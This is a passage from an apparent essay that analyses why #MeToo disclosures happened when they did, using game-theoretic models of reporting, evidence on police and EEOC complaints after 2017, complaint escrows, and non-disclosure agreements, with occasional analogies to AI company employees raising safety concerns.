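MacKinnon puts a lot of weight on Donald Trump's election. Opposing harassment had previously meant criticising Bill Clinton, whom many people on the left loved, but after 2016 it meant opposing Trump, which they were glad to do. Ashwini Tambe, who teaches women's studies at the University of Maryland, argues that women who could not touch Trump went after the harassers within their reach. Ermansons's behaviour fits this well. She had already described the incident on Facebook without naming anyone, and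 she added Horovitz's name the day after the election. But the Weinstein story broke eleven months after the election, and the O'Reilly scandal, which also came after it, faded. Anger at Trump also doesn't explain Nelson's disclosure, since she had voted for him, or at least supported him.

All of these causes could have worked alongside thresholds. A hostile political mood might make people more willing to speak, and a newspaper or website might make the speakers easier to see. But the threshold account is then compatible with almost any cause, so it is hard to say what it adds.

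### Forecasts and explanations after the event

Milano's post illustrates why Sunstein thinks nobody could have forecast the wave. The post began with a suggestion from a friend of a friend, which no survey of women's attitudes could have predicted. Sunstein also points out that we see history only once, so we cannot check how often the same conditions would have led to nothing.

In an experiment published in 2006, the sociologists Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let thousands of people download unfamiliar songs from a website. They divided the participants at random into groups, each of which could see only its own download counts. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but otherwise a song could be a hit in one group and a flop in another. Downloading a song is trivial compared with accusing an employer, but the result supports Sunstein's claim that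 when people respond to one another, the same starting point can lead to very different outcomes.

An account that can't predict anything might still explain an event, but only if it rules something out, and thresholds assigned after the event rule out very little. Even now, nobody can be sure who had a threshold of zero, and Sunstein's own choice of early speakers shifts. His academic article gives the central place to Judd, while in SBS's *Why social movements like #MeToo seem to come out of nowhere* he picks out Milano and the actress Lena Dunham.

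The wave may instead have been sudden because millions of people read about Weinstein, saw Milano's invitation and answered it, without caring how many others had done so. There were about half a million tweets on the first day, nearly as many on the second, and then roughly 700,000 over the following week. A single announcement that reached everyone at once could produce that pattern as easily as a chain of people prompting one another could.

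The accounts of individual women are better evidence. Nelson, Burr and Mestecky had all known what happened to them for decades, and Nelson and Mestecky say that somebody else's statement moved them to speak. So premise 3 holds in a modest form, which is that some people will speak only after others have, and they differ in what they need to see first. Assuming that each person needs a fixed number of others to speak first is a useful simplification, but Mestecky's behaviour contradicts it.

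This limits what anyone can learn about AI companies from the views of staff alone. A survey showing that most researchers at a company were frightened would establish only that a wave was possible, as surveys of harassment did for decades before 2017. Knowing what happened to the last person who spoke up, and how many of their colleagues saw it, would be more informative.

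## Why several accusers are safer than one

Premise 4 is that each person who speaks makes the next one safer or more credible. If so, a woman who waits for others may be making a sensible choice. Economists have modeled this choice, and the main model about #MeToo is in Cheng and Hsiaw's *Reporting Sexual Misconduct in the #MeToo Era* (2020).

Other accusers can help an accuser in two ways. They can corroborate her account, which matters because harassment usually happens in private and a dispute often comes down to one person's word against another's. Only one accuser besides Andrea Constand testified at Bill Cosby's first trial, and the jury deadlocked. Five others testified at the retrial, and the jury convicted him. The retrial took place after six months of #MeToo, however, so the extra witnesses were not the only difference. Other accusers can also make it harder for an institution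 to do nothing. CBS resisted removing its chief executive, Les Moonves, after a first group of women accused him of sexual misconduct, but its board forced him out after more women complained. (Moonves denied the accusations.) The board could have done this without changing its mind about whether the first women were telling the truth.

### Two victims

The numbers in this example are invented. A woman is deciding whether to report a man whom her company will punish only if two people report him. If she reports him and somebody else does too, she gains 10 for seeing him punished and being believed. If hers is the only report, she loses 6 to retaliation and gossip. If she stays quiet, she gets 0. If the chance of a second report is p, reporting is worth 10p − 6(1 − p), which is positive only if p is above 6/16, or 0.375.

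She thinks there is a 0.5 chance that he has another victim, and a 0.6 chance that such a victim would report him. The chance of a second report is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, which gives reporting an expected value of −1.2, so she stays quiet. Later she reads several newspaper stories about similar men, and her estimate that he has another victim rises to 0.9. The chance of a second report rises to 0.54, and the expected value of reporting rises to 2.64. She would now report him, although a lone report would still leave her 6 worse off and nobody at her company has spoken.

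Much depends on the 0.6. The other victim, if she exists, faces the same decision and has to guess what the first woman will do. If both put the chance of another victim at 0.5, each should report only if she is more than 75% sure that the other would. Each will therefore do what she expects the other to do, so they could both report or both stay silent. Game theorists call this a coordination problem. If both instead put the chance of another victim at 0.9, each needs to be only about 42% sure, which makes reporting easier but does not rule out silence.

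### Cheng and Hsiaw's model

Cheng and Hsiaw add a realistic complication that leaves only one answer. Their model has a manager, his many employees, and an outside party that can punish him, such as a personnel department, the police or public opinion.

Each manager has a fixed average for how badly he treats employees. An employee's experience, x, is that average plus a random element. A positive x means misconduct, and a higher x is worse. She knows her own x but not the manager's average or anyone else's x. She starts with no idea of how he behaves in private, so her own experience is her only clue to what happened to her colleagues.

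All the employees decide at the same moment whether to report. Staying quiet is worth 0. An employee who reports gets a benefit of w times x, from a sense of justice or duty, and pays a fixed cost c. If the outside party does not punish the manager, she also suffers retaliation of b times x, where b is smaller than w. The chance of punishment is g times r, where r is the share of employees who report and g measures how strongly the outside party responds to reports. Her expected gain from reporting misconduct is therefore:

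x(w − b(1 − gr)) − c

An accuser faces a real risk of failure. Cheng and Hsiaw cite EEOC figures in which only 23% of sexual harassment charges ended in the accuser's favour.

Suppose, again only for illustration, that w = 3, b = 2, g = 1 and c = 6. An employee whose x is above 6 gains by reporting even if nobody else does. Ambra Battilana, who went to the police alone within hours, behaved like someone in this range. An employee whose x is below 2 loses by reporting even if everybody else does. Anyone between 2 and 6 has to guess what her colleagues will do.

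To find the cutoff, suppose that everyone reports if her x is above it. (The paper calls the cutoff a "threshold", but it measures how bad the experience was, whereas a threshold in Granovetter's sense measures how many others have spoken.) For an employee exactly at the cutoff, r is the share of colleagues whom the manager treated worse than her. She has nothing to compare her experience with, so every share from 0 to 1 seems equally likely, and on average she expects half of her colleagues to report. Her expected gain is then x(3 − 2 × ½) − 6, or 2x − 6, which is zero when x is 3. Employees therefore report if their x is above 3 and stay quiet if it is below. The general formula for the cutoff is c/(w − b(1 − g/2)), and Cheng and Hsiaw prove that this is the only equilibrium.

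Now suppose the manager treats everyone almost identically, at about 2.5, and they all know this. If they all reported him, each would gain 2.5 × 3 − 6 = 1.5, but almost nobody reports because 2.5 is below the cutoff. The paper calls this an open-secret equilibrium.

The doubt starts with the employees at 2 or below, who will never report. An employee just above 2 knows that about half of her colleagues had a slightly milder experience than she did, so they may well be below 2. Support from the other half isn't enough at her level, so she stays quiet too. The employee slightly above her can work this out and so can't count on her either. The same reasoning rules out reporting at each level in turn up to 3, where the support of half is just enough. If everyone's experience had been exactly the same and this was common knowledge, the doubt wouldn't arise, and the employees could all report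 or all stay quiet. Few people would reason through all these steps, but someone who thinks "I don't know how many would back me up" will probably make the same choice.

### Widespread misconduct and the lone victim

Cheng and Hsiaw define under-reporting as occurring when a lower cutoff would make some employees better off and none worse off. They prove that this happens if and only if misconduct is widespread. In the illustration, misconduct is widespread if the average experience is above 3, or if it is between 2 and 3 and the employees' experiences are similar enough that most of them were treated about that badly.

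When a man has many victims, more of them report him, but more also stay quiet because they mistakenly believe they would lack support. This is surprising because a man with fifty victims has fifty potential witnesses against him, so his victims ought to find it easiest to report. Suppose the victims' experiences average 4, with a standard deviation of 1. About 84% of employees are then above the cutoff of 3 and report. An employee at 2.9 stays quiet because she expects only about half to report. If she had known the true figure, she would have gained by reporting and would have made the others slightly safer. An employee who is the only victim makes no such mistake, because nobody would back her up if she reported, and staying quiet may be the best of her bad options.

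The "only if" half of the result depends on the definition of under-reporting. The lone victim's silence does not count, however badly the manager treated her, because no change in the cutoff would help her. Cheng and Hsiaw also consider a simpler definition that counts any unreported misconduct, under which everyone between 0 and 3 under-reports, whether the manager is a serial harasser or has a single victim. The proposition is therefore about which silent victims would speak up if they knew how much support they had. Learning that others will speak can lead a prolific harasser's victims to report, but the lone victim needs better evidence or protection from retaliation.

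### What makes people readier to report

The next table applies the formulas in the paper and its online appendix to the same invented numbers, changing one thing at a time.

| Change to the illustration | Cutoff |
|---|---|
| None | 3 |
| The manager has only two employees | 2.4 |
| The outside party responds half as strongly to reports | 4 |
| Employees who stay quiet also benefit (by 1 times x) if he is punished | 4 |
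| The company acts only if at least 90% of employees report | 5 |
| A successful accuser wins damages as large as the retaliation she risked | 2 |

With only two employees, each report does more to get the manager punished, so a less serious experience is enough to prompt one.

The fourth row complicates premise 4. If the company removes a harasser, the women who said nothing are rid of him too, without having taken any risk, so a growing number of reporters can make speaking up seem unnecessary as well as safe. This raises the cutoff. If the benefit to the women who stayed silent were larger than the retaliation, the effect of numbers would reverse, and each additional reporter would give the next one less reason to speak.

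The fifth row fits a star performer. In one version of the model, the company does not care how he treats people, but complaints cost it money through resignations, lawsuits and bad publicity. It fires him only when those costs exceed the extra money he brings in compared with a replacement. The more valuable he is, the more people have to report him before he is fired, and the worse each one's experience has to be before she risks reporting him.

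Damages look like a simple remedy only because the model assumes that every accuser tells the truth. MacKinnon's remark about Judd, who was not suing anybody, is relevant because a large enough reward might bring in more accusers while making each of them easier to doubt.

Alarming public news also lowers the cutoff. Suppose employees share a belief about how badly managers tend to behave, and news makes that belief more pessimistic. Each employee now thinks her colleagues are more likely to have had bad experiences, and she knows they have seen the same news, so she is willing to report something less serious than before. In the illustration, the cutoff can lie almost anywhere between 2 and 6, depending on how alarming or reassuring the shared belief is. Cheng and Hsiaw think #MeToo worked this way. Private messages to each employee would do less, because employees wouldn't know that their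 colleagues had received them too.

But the employees in the model all decide at once, so it describes an event that changes everyone's guesses at the same time. It cannot describe a disclosure cascade, in which people speak after seeing others do so. It therefore supports the suggestion that the October 2017 wave came from a single announcement that reached millions of people at least as well as it supports the suggestion that people prompted one another in a chain.

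Harsh penalties for harassers can also discourage victims from reporting. If the penalties lead the worst managers to stop mentoring junior women, a woman whose mentor harasses her has some reason to think that he is not one of the worst. She therefore expects fewer colleagues to have similar stories and becomes less willing to report him. If well-behaved managers withdraw instead, for fear that someone will misinterpret them, victims become more willing to report, but women lose good mentors. Cheng and Hsiaw do not claim to know which is more common.

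### When some accusers lie

Cheng and Hsiaw justify leaving out lies with evidence that they are rare. In the FBI's 2008 statistics, 6% of rape cases were classed as "unfounded", and the rate of fabrication was probably lower because that category includes truthful reports that did not meet the legal definition. But these were reports to the police, and people may lie about a colleague to an employer or a newspaper at a different rate.

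Lee and Suen (2020), in *Credibility of Crime Allegations*, allow for liars and give them the same potential gains and losses as real victims, which makes the two as hard as possible to tell apart. Victims and liars still differ because a real victim knows that the man has committed sexual misconduct at least once, and people who commit it tend to do so more than once.

The risk of being the only accuser keeps many victims quiet, but it also deters liars, who have less reason to expect a second accuser. In the two-victim illustration, suppose a real victim puts the chance that there is another victim at 0.8, while a liar, who lacks the victim's knowledge, puts it at 0.3. If another victim would report with probability 0.6, the real victim's chance of support is 0.48 and the liar's is 0.18. Only the real victim's chance is above the 0.375 needed to make speaking worthwhile, so only she speaks.

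Once one woman has spoken, a second accuser knows she is not alone, and a liar would gain as much as a victim by joining in. The American Economic Association, summarising the model, notes that victims are more likely than liars to come forward first. Lee and Suen conclude that the public is rational to believe delayed reports less. This weakens premise 4, because speaking is weaker evidence when it is safer. But that conclusion applies only on average, and evidence about an individual can outweigh it. Cynthia Burr's friend, for example, had heard her account long before the wave of accusations began.

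### When the accused plans ahead

The accused can also be strategic. In a model Pei (2018) developed with Bruno Strulovici, a potential abuser chooses which of his subordinates to abuse. Each subordinate knows only whether he abused her, and each has private reasons for or against reporting him, so some victims stay quiet and some non-victims may accuse him. A judge then decides how much the reports prove.

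If the punishment is severe and it takes two reports to convict, the abuser has a reason to stop at one victim. This reverses Lee and Suen's reasoning. A woman he has abused thinks it less likely that he abused anyone else, so she doubts that anyone will support her. A woman who merely dislikes him has more reason to think that a real victim will support her false report. The reports become a poor guide to guilt, so the abuser has less to fear from the judge and abuse becomes more common.

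Part of the trouble is how the judge adds up accusations. Imagine two unrelated accusations against the same man, each 60% likely to be true. The chance that at least one is true is 84%. A judge would convict him if the standard were 80% certainty that he did something, but not if it were 80% certainty about a particular act. Pei and Strulovici find that judging each accusation separately can make reports more informative when the punishment is severe. Many people would find this hard to accept, since the number of accounts is what made the cases against Weinstein and Cosby so persuasive. The two positions are compatible if the accounts corroborate each other, meaning they are so similar that each makes the others more likely to be true.

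The models differ mainly in whether they attribute a harasser's number of victims to his character or to his planning. Cheng and Hsiaw attribute it to character, and so in effect do Lee and Suen, who rely on repeat offending. The best-known cases became famous partly because the men had many accusers, so they support this view less than they seem to. A man who carefully chose one victim would rarely appear in a newspaper, so the public record can't show how common such men are.

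Another model, by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel, has a single whistleblower and a wrongdoer who can threaten her. If an inspector comes only when she has complained, the wrongdoer can infer from a visit that she did. The inspector may do better by sometimes coming without a complaint, so that a visit doesn't give her away. A lack of complaints could mean that nothing is wrong or that the threats are working. Having several possible complainants would protect her in a similar way, even if nobody corroborated her, and it seems to have protected the former Microsoft employees.

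### Complaints that wait for a match

In the two-victim illustration, the first woman stays quiet because she would lose 6 if she complained alone. She would avoid that loss if her complaint stayed sealed until somebody else complained about the same man. The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed such a service in 2012 and called it an information escrow. Brandeis International Business School's *Why do some incidents of sexual misconduct go unreported?* describes a workplace version, a "holding tank", in which an ombudsman keeps complaints secret until a certain number of people have named the same employee.

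Callisto, an American non-profit, runs an escrow for survivors of sexual assault at colleges. A student records what happened and identifies the man by a detail another victim would probably also know, such as his social media profile. If another student enters the same man, the system matches the two reports. Callisto originally passed matched reports to the college, but it later began putting survivors in touch with a lawyer, who explains their options.

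Good reporters did something similar in 2017 without any software. They spoke to women separately, and some women who would otherwise have stayed anonymous agreed to be named when a reporter could tell them that they would be the third or fourth to do so. The reporters then published the accounts together, so no one had to go first. After the journalist Glenn Whipp published accusations by 38 women against the film-maker James Toback, about 200 more got in touch with him. (Toback denied the accusations.)

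Suppose that putting a sealed complaint in escrow would do the woman in the illustration 2 units of harm, through the distress of writing it down and the risk of a leak. She should then use the escrow if the chance of a match is above 0.2, so she would use it even at 0.30, where she was too afraid to report openly. The other victim can reason in the same way, so the 0.6 should rise too. An escrow also helps with Lee and Suen's problem. If neither woman knew about the other when she complained, the second was not joining in, and her account is as credible as the first.

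Still, holding tanks may not increase reporting. The later version of the paper, Cheng and Hsiaw (2022), finds that a holding tank can discourage reporting because it raises the bar for anyone to see a complaint. Suppose a woman has a recording, and her employer would punish the man 80% of the time on her word and the recording alone. An ordinary report is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 6 = 6.8 to her. If the employer puts all complaints in a holding tank and the chance of a match is 0.54, making one is worth at most 5.4. The holding tank leaves her worse off, and the man stays in his job while her complaint waits. This is an argument against making the holding tank compulsory, since she could ignore an optional one.

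The Rotman School of Management, where Cheng teaches, raises another doubt: complainants may again be unsure whether their reports will lead to anything. An escrow removes the penalty for accusing alone, but a victim still can't be sure that anyone else will come forward, especially when few people use the service. If each victim has a 10% chance of using it, a user whose harasser has one other victim has a 10% chance of a match. With five other victims the chance is 41%, and with ten it is 65%. A small escrow will therefore mostly catch prolific offenders, and it will never catch an abuser who has only one victim.

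Usage is also weak evidence of how well an escrow works. Callisto has said that students who visit its website are several times more likely to report an assault than other students. But students who look for such a website are probably already thinking about reporting, so the comparison doesn't show how many reports the service caused. A better test would offer the service at some colleges, chosen at random, and compare reporting there with reporting at the others.

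Even an escrow that people use has drawbacks. It protects nobody while a complaint is sealed, so a man may harass a new employee when the ombudsman already holds a complaint about him. It also makes lying safer, because a liar no longer risks being the only accuser. Two people could conspire to create a match, although they could also conspire to make two open accusations.

Matching is harder for Psst, the deposit box for worried insiders described in the first section, than for Callisto. Callisto can match two students who name the same man, but Psst's lawyers have to judge whether two employees' concerns are similar enough to bring the employees together. Employees' identities are also harder to keep secret. If only four people worked on a safety test, their company could probably guess who had raised a concern about it, whether or not a second person had come forward.

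## What changed in reporting and retaliation after 2017

More victims came forward after October 2017, but that alone does not show that speaking had become safer. In the models, victims come forward when they expect more support or less punishment. People may also speak because a wrong has come to matter more to them, even if the danger is the same. Complaints would also have risen if harassment had increased, even if no one had become more willing to complain.

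### Reports to the police

The largest study, Levy and Mattsson's *The Effects of Social Movements* (2024), uses quarterly police figures to compare 31 members of the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. It classes a country's #MeToo movement as strong if Google search interest in the movement there was above the OECD median in October 2017. The strong group includes the United States and Sweden.

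They then compared reports of sex crimes with reports of other crimes before and after October 2017. Over the first six months, reports of sex crimes rose relative to other crimes by about 13% in countries where the movement was strong and by about 2% where it was weak. They estimate the movement's effect from this difference, at about 10%. Better policing can't explain the difference because it would have raised reports of burglary too, and something that affected sex crimes in every country that winter can't explain it either.

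However, the countries where the movement was strong tended to be richer and to have more English speakers. This would undermine the result only if something else raised reports of sex crimes, but not of other crimes, in those countries during those months. Levy and Mattsson know of no major change to the law on sex crimes in any of the 31 countries in that period. They also reran the analysis with various earlier start dates for the movement, and none produced as large an estimated effect. The main estimate narrowly misses the usual standard of statistical significance (p = 0.057) but meets it when they give larger countries more weight.

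Levy and Mattsson estimate that the movement led victims to report 26,371 more sex crimes in those six months in the 16 strong-movement countries they studied, a modest rise of 10%. In eight countries that gave figures to the United Nations, the police had heard about only 15% of sexual assaults, compared with 35% of other assaults. A 10% rise would turn 15% into 16.5%, so most victims still did not go to the police, even while millions of people were posting "me too".

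### More crimes or more willingness to report them?

The number of reports depends on how many crimes people commit and how many victims report them. Bocconi University's *The Impact of #MeToo on Sex Crimes* points out that if #MeToo made victims more willing to report and also deterred some offenders, the total might not change. Reports of older crimes avoid this problem. #MeToo could not change how many assaults men had committed in 2015, so if reports of those assaults suddenly rose after October 2017, victims must have become more willing to report.

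Levy and Mattsson applied this idea to records from eight American cities that give the dates of both the crime and the report. Reports made more than 30 days after the crime rose by 19%, and reports made within 30 days rose by 7%. Late reports of crimes committed before the movement began also rose. The rise in prompt reports is also encouraging because it could continue after the backlog of old cases runs out.

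In *Measuring Crime Reporting and Incidence*, Gauthier (2025) used delayed reports in police records from New York, Los Angeles, Cincinnati and Seattle between 2011 and 2019 to build a statistical model. The average delay was 197 days. He found that victims were already becoming more willing to report years before #MeToo, which then sped up the trend. He assumes that 30% of victims in 2011 eventually reported, and estimates that this share reached 72% by the end of the decade. He attributes about 23% of the increase to #MeToo, or roughly 10 of the 42 percentage points.

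The 72% figure is far higher than surveys of victims find, and it depends on the 30% figure, which does not come from the police records. The steady rise and the jump after October 2017 are better supported, since he finds both even if he assumes that every victim eventually reports. The steady rise fits poorly with the theory that a few speakers broke a long silence, because at least in these four cities, more and more people had been going to the police without a wave of disclosures.

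The National Crime Victimization Survey (NCVS), the main American survey of crime victims, seems to contradict both studies. It asks a large sample of people about crimes they have suffered, whether or not they told the police. *New Data*, from the National Sexual Violence Resource Center, states that the 2018 survey showed an increase in self-reported sexual assault and a decrease in reporting to the police. ICPSR's *Three decades of NCVS data show a recent drop in reporting* describes Fleming and colleagues' analysis of women's answers from 1992 to 2021, which also found a recent fall in reporting to the police.

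Conflicting findings about reporting could all be right, because police reports can rise while the share of assaults reported to the police falls. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 women in a survey mention an assault, and 40 of them went to the police. A few years later, 200 women mention one because they now count incidents they would once have left out, and 50 of them went to the police. Police reports have risen 25%, but the share of assaults reported has fallen from 40% to 25%.

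When the 2018 figures came out, the public radio station KCRW asked whether there had been more assaults or whether victims had become more willing to talk about them. Levy and Mattsson's analysis of the survey favours greater willingness to talk, or a broader idea of what counts as a sex crime. Gauthier takes the conflict as a reason to doubt the survey. Reports of old crimes seem to be better evidence, because the number of those crimes can no longer rise. If Levy and Mattsson are right about the survey, though, many women told an interviewer about an assault but never reported it to the police.

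### Who prompted whom

An effect of the movement as a whole is not evidence that one woman's statement prompted another's. *Reclaiming stigmatized narratives* (Gallagher, Stowell and colleagues, 2019) examined more than 1.5 million tweets from the first two weeks of #MeToo to try to isolate "reciprocal disclosures", which people make in reaction to seeing others disclose.

It is difficult to tell from tweets whether one woman's disclosure prompted another's. If a woman posts an hour after two of her friends, she may be responding to them, or all three may have read the same news about Weinstein. Friends also tend to be alike, so they would often post at about the same time even if they could not see one another's posts. And a collection of tweets leaves out the women who read their friends' posts and wrote nothing, who would be the best evidence of how often a friend's post fails to prompt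 a disclosure. Twitter could have measured the effect by hiding friends' posts from a random half of its users, but that would have been cruel.

Levy and Mattsson cannot separate the effect of famous accusers from the effect of friends. They doubt that the Weinstein scandal was enough by itself, because earlier scandals about men at least as prominent, such as Cosby, did not produce a large and lasting rise in searches about sexual misconduct.

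South Koreans could read about the Hollywood accusations in October 2017, but their own movement took off only in January 2018, after a prosecutor, Seo Ji-hyeon, described being sexually assaulted on live television. Perhaps South Korean women needed to see somebody risk making an accusation in their own country, with its own bosses and courts. One country can't establish that, but it fits the earlier observation that women could learn little from an accusation against Weinstein about what would happen if they accused a chef.

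If victims came forward because they expected support from others, reports in American crime records should have risen most for incidents with several victims. Levy and Mattsson found no such difference. The test is narrow, because a harasser's victims usually encounter him separately, and each encounter would count as a single-victim incident.

### Complaints about employers

The 2017 fiscal year is a convenient baseline for workplace sexual harassment charges filed with the EEOC because it ended on 30 September, five days before the Times published its Weinstein investigation. There were 6,696 charges that year (Claims Journal, 2018). The next year there were 7,609, an increase of 13.6%, according to Fisher Phillips' *Sexual Harassment Charges Increase Once Again, According To EEOC Stats* (2019). Charges of all kinds fell by about 10%. If sexual harassment charges had fallen at the same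 rate, there would have been about 6,000, so the actual number was roughly a quarter higher.

The increase was only 913 charges across the United States. Workers generally have 180 or 300 days to file, depending on the state, so the charges mostly concern recent conduct and cannot be compared with old cases. The charges alone cannot show whether the increase came from more harassment or from workers being more willing to complain.

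The later figures also don't make clear whether the increase lasted. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) counts 35,774 harassment charges in fiscal year 2024, the most since the agency began publishing the series in 2010. That total includes harassment over race, disability and every other ground the law covers. Charges of all kinds were also rising, from a ten-year low of 61,331 in 2021 to 88,531 in 2024.

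The evidence that the effect lasted is stronger for reports to the police. In a 2025 version of their paper, Levy and Mattsson again put the effect at about 10% and found that it lasted until their data ended, 15 to 27 months after the movement began. Searches about sexual misconduct had declined by then, so the effect outlasted the burst of attention. But their American data stop at the end of 2019, as do Gauthier's. The victim survey continues to 2021 and shows a smaller share of women going to the police. It is unclear whether #MeToo still makes people more willing to report in 2026.

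### Who spoke and who stayed silent

The police data don't support critics' claim that the movement mostly served white women with good jobs. Levy and Mattsson found almost the same increase in reporting for Black and white victims, and no large differences between richer and poorer counties. Gauthier found particularly large effects on Black and Hispanic victims and on juveniles. In a March 2018 poll, more women felt that the movement represented them than felt it did not, by 28 percentage points among white women, 40 among Black women and 45 among Hispanic women.

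Politics made more difference, with a larger increase in counties where fewer people had voted for Trump. Chen and Long (2024) found that sex-crime reports rose more in areas with less sexism. Victims there may have expected more sympathy or been more receptive to the movement's message.

This evidence does not show that low-paid workers found it easier to accuse their bosses. In these studies a victim's income is usually that of her county or neighbourhood, so a hotel's cleaner and its owner may be recorded as having the same income if they live in the same county. Reporting a man to the police is also different from complaining to the person who decides your shifts. The EEOC figures leave out many insecure workers because the federal law against sex discrimination covers only employers with at least 15 employees and does not protect independent contractors. Many nannies and freelancers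 therefore cannot file a charge.

Prominent men faced more consequences. Levy and Mattsson cite a New York Times count of 201 who lost powerful positions in the movement's first year. Reporters want stories about such men, but few would have gone to Memphis to report on Jacquelyn Hines's supervisor. In a poll a year after the movement began, more Americans agreed than disagreed that it had changed things only for famous people.

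### What speaking cost after 2017

There is much less evidence about retaliation than about reporting. The law firm NT Lakis counts 42,301 retaliation charges at the EEOC in fiscal year 2024, which made up 47.8% of all charges, down from 56.8% the year before. The drop is weak evidence of progress because the figures cover retaliation for every kind of discrimination complaint and depend on how many workers complained. Workers who stay silent because they expect punishment never file a retaliation charge, so the count could fall because bosses behaved better or because workers were more afraid.

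Better evidence would be the share of harassment complainants whom employers punished before and after 2017, measured the same way both times. The 2003 study of rudeness and other mistreatment cannot provide the earlier figure.

The government has not become more active on complainants' behalf either. Workers filed 91,503 charges of all kinds in fiscal year 2025, according to HRMorning's *New EEOC Report*. The EEOC filed 93 lawsuits, about one for every thousand charges, and Seyfarth Shaw's *Frozen Pipeline* (2025) calls that total a ten-year low. The agency has also rescinded its 2024 guidance on harassment, although the law firm SGR (2026) notes that it still won significant sexual harassment cases. Lawsuits are a small part of the agency's work, and in 2025 it secured a record $528 million for workers before any case reached court.

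Reports to the police often did not lead to an arrest. In the United States, sex-crime reports that led to an arrest rose by 4% after #MeToo, while those that did not rose by 10%. Statistics Canada's *Police-reported sexual assaults in Canada before and after #MeToo, 2016 and 2017* similarly shows that police identified fewer suspects after #MeToo, though they charged the same proportion of those they identified. This is presumably in part because older assaults are harder to investigate. Offenders may still face more risk than before, since Gauthier's arrest rate, which also counts unreported crimes, rose from about 15% in 2011 to 37% in 2019.

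Accusers can also face defamation suits. The best-known example concerned domestic abuse rather than workplace conduct. In 2018 the actress Amber Heard described herself in the Washington Post as a public figure representing domestic abuse, without naming her former husband, Johnny Depp. He sued, and in 2022 a Virginia jury found that she had defamed him. He was awarded more than $10 million, and she won $2 million on a counterclaim. Accusers have also sued for defamation. The writer E. Jean Carroll sued Donald Trump over his denials that he had sexually assaulted her, and juries awarded her more than $88 million in total in 2023 and 2024. Two cases can't show whether such suits became more common, but people considering an accusation against a rich man would probably have heard of Depp's.

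#MeToo may also have harmed women who accused nobody. The economist Marina Gertsberg found that junior women in academic economics started fewer research projects after #MeToo, largely because they began fewer collaborations with new male colleagues at their own universities. This resembles the withdrawal of mentors in Cheng and Hsiaw's model. In Hollywood, women gained in at least one respect. Hong Luo and Laurina Zhang found that producers who had worked with Weinstein became more likely to hire female writers. In France, according to a study that Levy and Mattsson cite, women became more willing to quit abusive workplaces, although the workplaces had not changed. These women may have preferred leaving to complaining.

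### Did the early disclosures make speaking safer?

Levy and Mattsson compared survey responses from students at 21 American universities in 2015 and 2019. The share of sexual assault victims who reported an assault to the university rose by about 5 percentage points, or 40%. But students did not expect better treatment, as they should have if speaking had become safer. They were no more likely to think that campus officials would take a report seriously or investigate it fairly, and women were less likely to think so than before. Victims who did not report were as likely as before to say that they felt ashamed or that nobody would believe them.

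The largest change was in the proportion who said the assault had not been serious enough to report, which fell by 13 percentage points. Victims also became more likely to tell friends and family, which they would have had little reason to do if the main change had been in how they expected officials to respond. Surveys of adults show a similar pattern. People became less likely to say that sexual harassment at work was no longer a problem, but no less likely to say that women who complain often cause more problems than they solve. In an October 2018 poll, 24% of employed Americans said #MeToo had made them realise they might have been victims of harassment at work.

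Cheng and Hsiaw's formula shows how this could happen. In the earlier illustration, an employee reported her manager if her experience was worse than 3. If the value she places on justice, w, rises from 3 to 4 while the fixed cost of reporting and the severity of retaliation stay the same, the cutoff falls from 3 to 2. Many more people will report, although a woman whose report fails will suffer as much as before.

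The surveys don't rule out that reporting became somewhat safer. The campus survey had no comparison group unaffected by #MeToo, it covered students rather than employees, and its list of reasons for not reporting was slightly different in 2019. The researchers also did not measure what victims thought other people believed, which matters a great deal in a threshold model. And victims may have been safer afterwards because many had come forward, as in Cheng and Hsiaw's model.

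Many people seem to have spoken up because misconduct had come to seem more serious, rather than because speaking had become safer, as is commonly claimed. If speaking did become safer, that may have been because they spoke up. The first people to follow an early speaker would then have risked nearly as much retaliation as she did. An alarming accident at an AI company could likewise make its staff take safety problems more seriously, and more of them would then speak up even if their managers were as ready to punish them as before.

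## Non-disclosure agreements in harassment cases

A woman who has come to see her boss's conduct as serious, and is ready to say so publicly, may have signed a non-disclosure agreement. Premise 5 is that these agreements suppress disclosure, and Weinstein's settlements with women are the standard example. How much an agreement suppresses depends on what it forbids and who has signed it.

### What each kind of agreement forbids

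A settlement NDA is signed after a complaint. The complainant gives up her legal claim and promises not to reveal what happened, in return for money from her employer or the man she accused. Often she must also keep the sum secret. The employer may promise confidentiality too, for instance about why she left.

American lawyers call a secrecy term signed on hiring "pre-dispute" because it binds the worker before anything has gone wrong. Employers first used such terms to protect trade secrets, but some now draft them far more broadly. *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Externalities from Silence* (Sockin, Sojourner and Starr, 2022) quotes an employment contract from the Weinstein Company that covered private information about the "personal, social, or business activities" of its co-chairmen, including Weinstein. It also cites a survey in which NDAs of some kind covered 57% of American workers.

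A non-disparagement clause, like the one between William Saunders and OpenAI, bans criticism, so a former employee could break one by saying that her old firm treats women badly, even if she disclosed no facts.

Under compulsory private arbitration, an employee agrees, usually when she is hired, to take any dispute to a private arbitrator instead of a court. This doesn't by itself stop her from talking, but there is no public lawsuit or open hearing for reporters to cover, and many arbitration clauses also require confidentiality. Gretchen Carlson's contract with Fox News had an arbitration clause, which she tried to get around by suing Roger Ailes personally.

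An employee may have signed all four, sometimes in a single document, so a law that voids one can leave her bound by the others.

### Zelda Perkins's agreement

Perkins, the London assistant who confronted Weinstein in 1998, worked for his company Miramax and looked after him on his monthly trips to Europe. In *Written submission from Zelda Perkins*, her evidence to a committee of British MPs in March 2018, she says that he harassed her on nearly every occasion when they were alone. She warned a new assistant about him at the job interview. At the Venice film festival that year, the assistant told her that he had tried to rape her. Perkins confronted him, and both women resigned. (Weinstein has denied all allegations of non-consensual sex.)

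Perkins and her colleague wanted Weinstein prosecuted. Their lawyers said there was no realistic chance of it, because the alleged assault had happened in Italy, there was no physical evidence, and Weinstein was far richer than they were. Perkins then proposed telling Disney, which owned Miramax, and says that her lawyers found the idea funny. The lawyers offered only a claim for damages, and thought the most the women could expect was a year's salary each, about £20,000 for Perkins and £16,000 for her colleague. Perkins asked for £250,000 for the two of them because she wanted the sum to show that something serious had happened. The other side agreed within 48 hours.

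Perkins told the Women and Equalities Committee that one session of bargaining over the conditions ran from five in the afternoon until five the next morning (*Oral evidence*, 2018). Weinstein's lawyers wanted the name of everyone she had told. She refused, and gave up some of her own demands in exchange.

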